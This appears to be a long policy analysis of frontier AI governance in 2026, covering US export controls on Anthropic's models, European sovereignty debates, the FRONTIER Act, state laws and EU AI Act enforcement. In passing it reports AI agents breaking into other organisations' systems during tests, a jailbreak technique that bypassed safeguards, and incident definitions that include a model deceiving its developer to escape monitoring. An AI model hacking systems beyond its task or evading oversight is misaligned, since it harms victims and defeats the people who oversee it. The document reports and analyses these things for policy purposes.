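In his public announcement, Lutnick gave the bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks" as the reason, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His letter to the company contained conditions. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, lists three commitments that Anthropic made: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change. The letter gives no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

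Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer and more carefully worded. It promised government testers early access, but only to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to share information about significant jailbreaks, give staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a shared industry standard, which it described as voluntary.

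IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) called the conditions strict and concluded that Anthropic had become a highly regulated exporter. Neither list is that strict, because neither lets officials veto a release. But officials alone will judge whether Anthropic has kept its commitments, and the detailed terms are still secret, so the company would take a large risk by releasing a model over the government's objection.

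The order led Anthropic to train a new classifier that, by the company's own measurement, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Users everywhere got the stricter safeguard, but it made them hardly any safer if Anthropic is right about the original bypass.

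### European reactions

European officials could do little while the models were down. The Commission studied the consequences for European users, and its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. He called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty. French research minister Philippe Baptiste warned that an American "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics and the advanced sciences, IO+ reported.

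Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models, since Washington can shut off American ones at any time. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", meaning joint European investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing.

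Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought more investment was the wrong answer because Europe could not build models to compete with Mythos or Fable 5. He wanted Europe to secure access to such models through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats in trade policy.

Contracts alone would not have helped in June. Anthropic's customers had them and still lost access, because a company has to obey its government before its clients. Röttger's proposal therefore depends on the threats, which would have to worry Washington more than whatever prompted the order. The prospect of a tariff may not sway an official who believes a model could help Chinese intelligence.

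Building European models would take much longer and might fail. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that the French company Mistral had fallen far behind over the past two years, and that Europe lacked the large data centres and electricity it would need. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen said that one European supplier would not be enough. A more modest goal is to keep essential services running on weaker models that Europeans control. These models would not replace Mythos for finding software flaws, but they would limit the damage from a sudden cut-off.

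Dependence on American models also affects the argument for European leadership. The European Commission has its own power to restrict a model in the EU, but European officials will find it harder to use that power against an American developer if they fear losing access to its best systems. The June order gave them reason to fear that loss, although Washington did not aim the order at European law.

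### Testing agreements under pressure

CAISI's agreements to test models before release are voluntary, and so is the scheme in President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Spencer Fane notes that it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

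Under the scheme, a developer can give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also gave the Commerce Secretary a formal role in the consultations, and ten days later he used his export powers against Anthropic.

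The letter made the voluntary scheme much harder to refuse. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the scheme, S&P Global reported. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners, on the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned.

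The threat may appeal to safety advocates as a substitute for a law, because it gets officials early access to models without a vote in Congress. But it works only while the people in charge are willing to carry it out, and a later administration could drop it at any time. It may also discourage candour. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release, and that did not protect it, so the next developer that finds a weakness in its own safeguards may be more careful about whom it tells. The White House Accord does not solve this problem, because it is voluntary too.

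### Purchasing, consumer law and Congress

The government can also refuse to buy from a company. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which put it on a national security blacklist. Anthropic sued, and a judge threw out the Pentagon's directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) still described the company as blacklisted on 12 June, so the label's legal status was probably not settled.

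Purchasing power has limited effect on a company with enough private customers to do without the government. The government's aims also matter, and in this case officials used that power to punish a developer for keeping restrictions on its own technology. Sacks denied that the quarrel had anything to do with the export order, but Just Security observed that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic's models and recommended that the department publish its reasons.

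Consumer law works more slowly. The Federal Trade Commission Act broadly bans unfair and deceptive business practices, so the commission can investigate an AI company without a law specific to AI. A developer that exaggerated its model's safety to customers could break the act. But the commission generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, and the act is poorly suited to cases where a model, during a test, attacks an organisation that never bought anything from the developer.

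Congress can compel testimony and documents, a power that passes to the Democrats in January 2027. Senator Ed Markey suggested on election night that they would issue many subpoenas, according to Lau and colleagues. They have not decided how to organise the work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. House members from both parties have also formed a caucus that plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, drawing on contacts in industry and the intelligence services. Hearings can embarrass a company and show legislators what a law should cover, but they cannot take a model offline.

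### Chips as a second test of the same power

The Commerce Department has much more experience with controls on chips than on models, and the law is clearer for chips because they are physical objects that someone ships. Its record on chips is still mixed. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

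If each of those chips does about as much work as an H100, the approved total would equal roughly 5% of the 17.1 million H100 equivalents that UNU gave for the whole world. By that date the sellers had not yet delivered any of these chips, and Nvidia later said that it had stopped sending the H200 to Chinese customers, so the approvals are better evidence of what the law lets officials permit than of what China has received.

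One month later, the same department used the same statute to bar all foreigners, including British and Japanese users, from a chatbot. Each decision may be defensible on its own, but together they suggest that the statute sets few limits on how officials weigh commerce against security, and that a company's relations with the administration could affect the outcome.

That suspicion grew in November 2026 because of a dispute over enforcement involving Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents had investigated the company for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Members of Congress criticised Lutnick for not acting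 sooner, and House Democrats began to examine whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family had influenced him.

On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, the export blacklist. As of July it had made no additions since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a CSIS count that S&P Global cites. At the time, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security was asking for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. More money may help the bureau curb smuggling, but it would not have changed the approvals for Tencent and Alibaba, which were policy decisions.

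A week earlier, on 16 November, the department had issued an interim rule on another gap in the controls. Chinese developers could not buy the most restricted chips, but they could rent computing power on them from data centres in other countries. Like the letter to Anthropic, the rule is meant to control who uses a technology remotely as well as who receives it. Both may therefore raise the question of whether remote use is an export.

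Congress could answer that question by legislating. Members of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and Jeffries and the current speaker, Mike Johnson, support the idea. One candidate, the updated AI OVERWATCH Act described by Lau and colleagues, would permanently ban Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. It would also remove, at least for the banned chips, the discretion that let the Commerce Department approve the H200 sales.

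## Whether the United States will pass lasting rules

The argument for American leadership depends on the United States adopting rules that stay in force after the officials who wrote them leave office. Since October 2023, two presidents have issued orders on frontier AI, but Congress has passed no law on it. An order can work fast, as the export order against Anthropic did, but the next president can quickly cancel it.

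### Federal policy since 2023

President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order, which included reporting duties, on the day he returned to office, and no mandatory federal reporting has replaced those duties. His allies in Congress then put much of their effort into stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led a push in 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip it from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin is hard to interpret because Cruz voted with the majority once his side had lost, and a senator who cares about states' rights could vote the same way as one who wants strict federal rules. The vote shows that the Senate would not block state AI laws without offering something in exchange, but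 it doesn't show that the Senate would pass federal rules.

Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order could only threaten lawsuits and withhold funds. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported the same month that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

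On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework listing what it wanted in a federal law. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes it as calling for sweeping preemption of state AI laws. States would keep their general laws on children, consumers and zoning, and could still decide how their own agencies use AI. The White House opposed any new federal body to regulate AI broadly and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards.

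The summer's break-ins had little effect on Congress. In September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Congress still had not passed them by early December.

Trump signed the White House Accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the arrangement, according to the Associated Press. He called the accord morally binding, but no regulator can fine a company for breaking it. A company that publicly promised an audit and skipped it might face a complaint about deceptive business practices, though nobody has tested that.

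The accord and the FRONTIER Act both include internal controls and outside auditors, but the bill would make them duties with penalties.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published two texts in the summer of 2026. The Great American AI Act, released on 4 June, was a 269-page draft for public comment whose subjects included the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. It reworks part of the draft after seven weeks of comments, according to a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases. People sometimes confuse the two, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mistakenly dates the FRONTIER Act to June.

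The texts differ in ways that affect how long the rules would last. The June draft gave oversight to CAISI, the federal testing body, and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Its audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. It would give oversight to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but provides almost no funding.

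The bill has three layers of duties. Any company that has begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model it releases. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. The "very large" developers would face a second kind of check.

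The yearly audit covers only whether a company followed its own plan. The second check covers whether the plan is good enough. For this, a very large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Under Secretary, which would see unredacted records and report at least every six months. The organisation would review a model's internal use, the stage that most worries supporters of American action, as well as its release.

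The standard for safeguards is loose. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, they are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer expects $100 billion of benefits from a model and the verifier sees a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. The test therefore allows more danger when a product is more valuable. The Under Secretary could write stricter minimum requirements, but a later Under Secretary could relax them.

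The verifier also has no power to stop a developer from acting. It can recommend corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The bill fines a developer for failing to respond, but not for responding that it disagrees.

#### Incident reports

A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. These incidents include loss of control of a model, theft of its weights, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.

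It is unclear whether the rule would have covered the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. The bill does not define loss of control, and its clause on unauthorised access concerns a model's own weights and does not mention other people's computers. If it had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in to the Commerce Department by 15 August, since its security team had documented it by 12 August. That deadline fell 26 days before the company wrote to Australia. But the report would have been confidential, and nothing in the bill obliges a developer to warn the victim.

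#### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No existing federal law explicitly gives an official that power.

An order could begin as a provisional one, which could halt a model for up to 45 days on the basis of a preliminary judgement. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide and would have to justify the order with evidence. To extend the restrictions, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. The final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could mean up to ten years in prison.

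This procedure is much more careful than the one Commerce used against Anthropic in June. It requires written reasons, conditions for lifting the order and notice to Congress within three days. But except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, and a company can lose many customers in 45 days.

The trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk, is also broader than it sounds. The bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Read literally, this covers a present chance of a disaster that is not itself near. The Secretary would have plenty of room to act but would never have to, even after a warning from a verifier.

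Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of such a risk only in this way. The bill might not have prevented the June order, which officials justified by the danger of foreign users obtaining the technology.

#### An office with little behind it

A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the many jobs that the bill gives the Under Secretary, from licensing verifiers to reviewing every incident report. Its criticism seems fair, because the bill creates the position in a single line among its definitions. The fees it would collect from large developers would also cover only the cost of registering them.

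The timetable is also slow, with only the emergency power available immediately. If the president signed the July text on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary's main regulations would be due by 28 December 2027, and the first safety plans and audits by 1 July 2028. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the government licensing the first one. If it granted that licence on the day the regulations were due, the deadline would be 28 December 2028, about three weeks before the next president took office.

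### Whether states could go further

The most contested part of the bill is Section 9, which in the June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that trade groups such as the Business Software Alliance supported the draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO union federation objected to the preemption. The leaders of a House commission on AI, who include the Democrat Ted Lieu, called it no basis for "productive dialogue". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

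The July text is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce their general laws. Public Knowledge now supports the bill as a result, according to Rep. Lori Trahan.

The word "new" in the July wording leaves it unclear whether laws already in force would survive. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the clause is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but judges may give more weight to the text than to a sponsor's summary.

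The other problem is that the federal duties apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, while the ban on state rules protects developers of every size. If a small, cheaply trained model turned out to be dangerous, this law would impose no duties on its developer, and states could not require audits or reporting.

On 19 November Trahan released a new outline that turns the clause into floor preemption, under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. For incident reports, a state's 15-day deadline would give way to the federal 72 hours, but a 24-hour deadline would stand. Under the July text, a state might have no deadline at all. The change should also close the gap for smaller developers, although Trahan has not released the full wording.

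The outline is better for safety but harder to pass. Technology companies want a federal law largely so they can follow one set of rules, which a floor would not give them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which the group's own economist assumed. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind. The group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which were enacted, and very few of them concern frontier models.

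Frontier developers face only a few state laws, and these closely resemble each other. A company that meets the shortest deadline and publishes the most detailed plan will mostly satisfy all of them. Complying could become more expensive if states diverge, as they may after the midterms, but the cost does not yet look like a strong reason for a federal ceiling.

### The votes

The current Congress is unlikely to pass lasting rules. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. Unless the bill becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsor, Representative Trahan, will have to reintroduce it.

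Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. If they all vote together, they can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so they would also need four Republicans. Democrats could change that rule with a simple majority, but they would gain little because Trump could still veto the bill.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. In a full Senate that is 67 votes, including at least 11 of the 44 Republicans. In the House it is 288 votes, including at least 29 of the 173 Republicans, if all 432 members counted so far vote. With every House seat filled, it is 290.

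| Step | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed | House votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill the president will sign | 60 | 4 | 217 | 0 |
| Override a veto | 67 | 11 | 288 | 29 |

*House figures assume 432 members voting, and every row assumes that no Democrat defects.*

Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Lotz (2026), in *The new battle for Congress*, calls the veto the Democrats' next hurdle. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode only one veto, on the annual defence bill, in January 2021. That override is encouraging for anyone who hopes to attach AI rules to a defence bill, since members of both parties dislike voting against military pay.

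Winning over four Republican senators seems feasible, but winning over eleven would be much harder, so the president's attitude affects the outcome more than any other factor in the vote count.

### Whether to expect a law before 2029

Public opinion favours a law. An Annenberg survey from early 2026, cited by Hendrix, found that 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. Because the question combined AI with data centres, some of those voters may have cared only about electricity bills or a building site near their home.

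Republicans in Congress have also made proposals. Josh Hawley of Missouri has joined the Democrat Chris Murphy on a bill that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25, more than two-thirds, to advance a bill on energy permits that includes protections for electricity customers near data centres, but the bill also makes building easier.

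Only Congress can give Trump the preemption he wants, because an executive order cannot cancel a state law such as SB 53. One possible bargain would give him some preemption and give Democrats audits and incident reports, and the July text was close to that. Senator Bernie Sanders, who caucuses with the Democrats, told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that Trump may be persuadable because he "changes his mind every day".

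The bargain is getting harder to strike. Trahan's outline removes much of the preemption, and Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte has not signed on. Democrats have less reason to accept the July compromise now that they have won the election, but they still lack the votes to pass a bill without Republicans.

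Democrats also disagree about what to pass. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes plans to introduce many bills in January. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new agency exists. Lieu wants developers to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Senators Mark Warner and Maria Cantwell have their own frameworks. Several committees will want a share of the work, and floor time is short. Some Democrats may also prefer campaigning on the issue in 2028 to letting Trump claim credit for solving it.

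Trump still describes AI as a race that the United States is leading and that regulation could slow. He has signed nothing on frontier AI that binds developers in general.

The United States seems somewhat less likely than not to pass a law with mandatory audits before January 2029. A narrower law, perhaps an incident-reporting rule inside a defence bill, is more likely. Another serious break-in could quickly change the chances of either, especially if the victims were American. In the earlier hypothetical example, the United States moved ahead of Europe once its chance of passing a law rose above one in three. The real chance may be higher than that, but the example assumed that the American law would be as strict as the European one, and the weakest law is the most likely to pass.

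### What the states have done

California and New York already have laws that resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act.

| Measure | Who carries the main duties | Main duties | Largest civil penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations with annual revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a safety plan, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
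| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the same size | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, pass a yearly audit, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day | Not enacted |

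The penalties differ more than the duties. A company that reported an incident 26 days late would owe up to $26 million under the federal bill but at most $1 million in California. Even $26 million is only about 0.5 per cent of three years' revenue for the smallest company in the bill's top tier, so publicity is probably the stronger deterrent for these companies.

Illinois's SB 315 includes a firm requirement for outside evaluation, which California and New York legislators dropped. The bill had passed by early June, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the Great American AI Act with the state laws.

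Under California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would certify developers who volunteered, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act has similar verifiers but makes them compulsory for the largest companies. It also gives the legal protection to the verifier, which nobody could sue over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

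### Whether California can do it instead

California is better placed than any other state to stand in for Congress. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so state courts and investigators can reach their staff and records. California's SB 53 also goes further than any federal rule by covering models before release. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

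California's legislature tried to go further with SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The midterms gave Democrats 30 governorships and full control of six more states, so other legislatures may follow California. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress.

But SB 53 is a transparency law, so California officials can use it to fine a company for hiding an incident but not to order the company to stop training a dangerous model. A state has no classified intelligence about foreign hackers, no say over exports and no seat in talks with China. California also depends heavily on the industry's tax payments. A stricter law would invite a lawsuit claiming that California was regulating the whole country's commerce, and Congress could override the law at any time.

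California has therefore required disclosure where the federal government has not. It could probably add mandatory audits, as Illinois has. Stopping a dangerous training run is much more plausibly a federal job, if only because a developer could move the run to a data centre in Texas and dispute California's jurisdiction while it finished. California is also losing some of its expertise to Washington, since Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047, won a House seat in November. He wants federal rules with independent checks.

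### Utah's bill and a letter from the White House

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House and a former Google sales manager, tried to pass a frontier law in a state that Trump's party controls. His HB 286 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and put its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. It would have required them to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan if they had a chatbot with a million monthly users that children could be expected to use. The bill would have let whistleblowers sue.

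A Utah AI bill that was no stricter than California's law on frontier risks cleared a state House committee with no votes against it. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate.

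The letter had no legal force, and state bills die for many reasons, so it may not have been decisive. But if it was, federal pressure can stop a state law without a preemption statute, at least where legislators want the president's goodwill. Such pressure has much less effect on Democrats. Connecticut's Democratic governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the computer industry's trade group asked him to veto it. Serious state rules are therefore likely to come mostly from Democratic states, and how much of the country they cover will depend on which party governs each state.

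Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in Utah's June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. The race was about more than AI, but the result suggests that a Republican can defy the White House on this subject and survive. He also signed a letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states opposing the preemption in the June draft. If some Republicans in Congress draw the same lesson from his win, Democrats could more easily find the four senators they need.

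### How easily each kind of rule can be undone

Executive Order 14365, the voluntary testing scheme of June 2026 and the White House Accord are no harder to undo than Biden's order was. The next president can quickly revoke the orders, and any company can leave the accord at any time. The accord might well survive a change of president if the companies found it useful, but its survival would then depend on their interests.

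A statute is much harder to remove, for the same reasons it is hard to pass. A repeal would have to pass both chambers, normally with 60 votes in the Senate, and get the president's signature, so 41 senators or a friendly president could usually block it. A law that passes narrowly in 2028 could easily last for decades.

Officials can still weaken a law that they cannot repeal, and the FRONTIER Act makes this fairly easy. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, so an administration that disliked the law could pick someone who shared its view and who could raise the thresholds until few companies qualified. Congress could leave the office without staff by refusing to fund it, and a Secretary could never issue an emergency order.

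The bill has one good protection against this. State attorneys general who opt in to the scheme would receive developers' reports and could sue developers, so enforcement would not depend wholly on the Justice Department. But they would opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, whereas the bill uses "shall" for the main rules. A hostile official might shut the states out by never writing those regulations. Changing "may" to "shall" would make the law noticeably more durable.

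The dispute over state law also affects whether rules would last. Under the July text, California and New York would lose at least some of their power to require reports and audits, and if the federal office later stopped working, they could not take over without another act of Congress. Under Trahan's floor, stricter state duties would remain in force alongside the federal ones, and states could add more if the federal government lost interest.

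## Whether the European Union will enforce its rules on American companies

The value of Europe's head start depends on how the European Commission uses the enforcement powers it gained on 2 August 2026. By early December it had only sent questions.

Four months is a short time for any regulator. But the incidents that most worry officials happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers tests.

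### What developers of the largest models must do

The European Union's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) sets four duties that apply only to models with systemic risk. A developer must evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, including those from developing the model, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

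These are in addition to lighter duties for all general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists those duties as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content.

The four duties are loosely worded. The Act doesn't specify how many weeks of testing are enough or how much risk a developer may accept. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the abilities of the most capable models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. An AI agent that can hack into companies fits that definition fairly easily.

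An open licence does not exempt a model that has systemic risk, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Models that reached the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. All three models that CSIS placed above 10^26 operations came out early enough to qualify for this transition period, but the models in the summer's incidents were newer.

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

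The EU published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk.

That chapter names four dangers that signatories must always examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model they release. They also agree to report serious incidents by a deadline that starts when they learn their model was involved. The deadlines range from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

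Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to file an initial report on the Medicare break-in within five days of documenting it, by 17 August, more than three weeks before it told Australia. OpenAI could argue that the rule did not apply because it concerns risks to the EU. The report would have gone to Brussels, not to the victim.

Under the European Union text, signatories may rely on the Code to show that they meet the four duties until an official European technical standard exists. Developers that do not sign must instead show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

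OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the Code's signatories, Arab48 reports. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its global affairs chief, complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest, especially the part on copyright.

Among the five leading American developers, only Meta rejected the safety chapter outright. That is good participation for a voluntary text, but OpenAI and Anthropic had signed it before their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Their signatures may now help the Commission, because it can compare their conduct with specific promises, whereas with Meta it would first have to argue about what the Act's general wording requires.

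### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August the Commission has had a series of powers, each more intrusive than the one before.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Ask a developer for documents and answers | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The answers were insufficient, or officials are investigating a systemic risk |
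| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Tell a developer to comply or to reduce a risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised serious concern |
| Market restriction (Article 93) | Tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

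Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the requests as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. But a company that refuses one risks a fine for the refusal alone, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Before demanding a corrective measure, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer under the Act. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The result might resemble the terms on which Anthropic got its models back in June, except that the developer could rely on a statute and appeal to an EU court.

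The Act's maximum fine is 3% at every step of enforcement, even if a developer ignores a demand to withdraw a model.

Evaluations have a different weakness because officials need access to the model. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, notes that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export order. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. If Washington barred all foreigners from a model that was still on sale in Europe, the developer might have to break American law to satisfy a European evaluation.

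### Whether a fine would deter

A developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion last year could be fined at most 3% of that, or $600 million, which is about eleven days of revenue. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with revenue below €500 million.

Suppose that an extra month of testing before a release would cost this developer a tenth of a month's sales, or about $167 million. If it thinks it has a one-in-five chance of getting the maximum fine for skipping the tests, the expected fine is $120 million, so skipping them is cheaper. Testing would be cheaper only if the chance exceeded about 28%.

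The Commission also tends to fine far below its maximum. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Apple's maximum fine would have been about $39 billion, so the actual fine was roughly 1.5% of what the law allowed. A fine on the same scale would cost the invented AI developer about $9 million.

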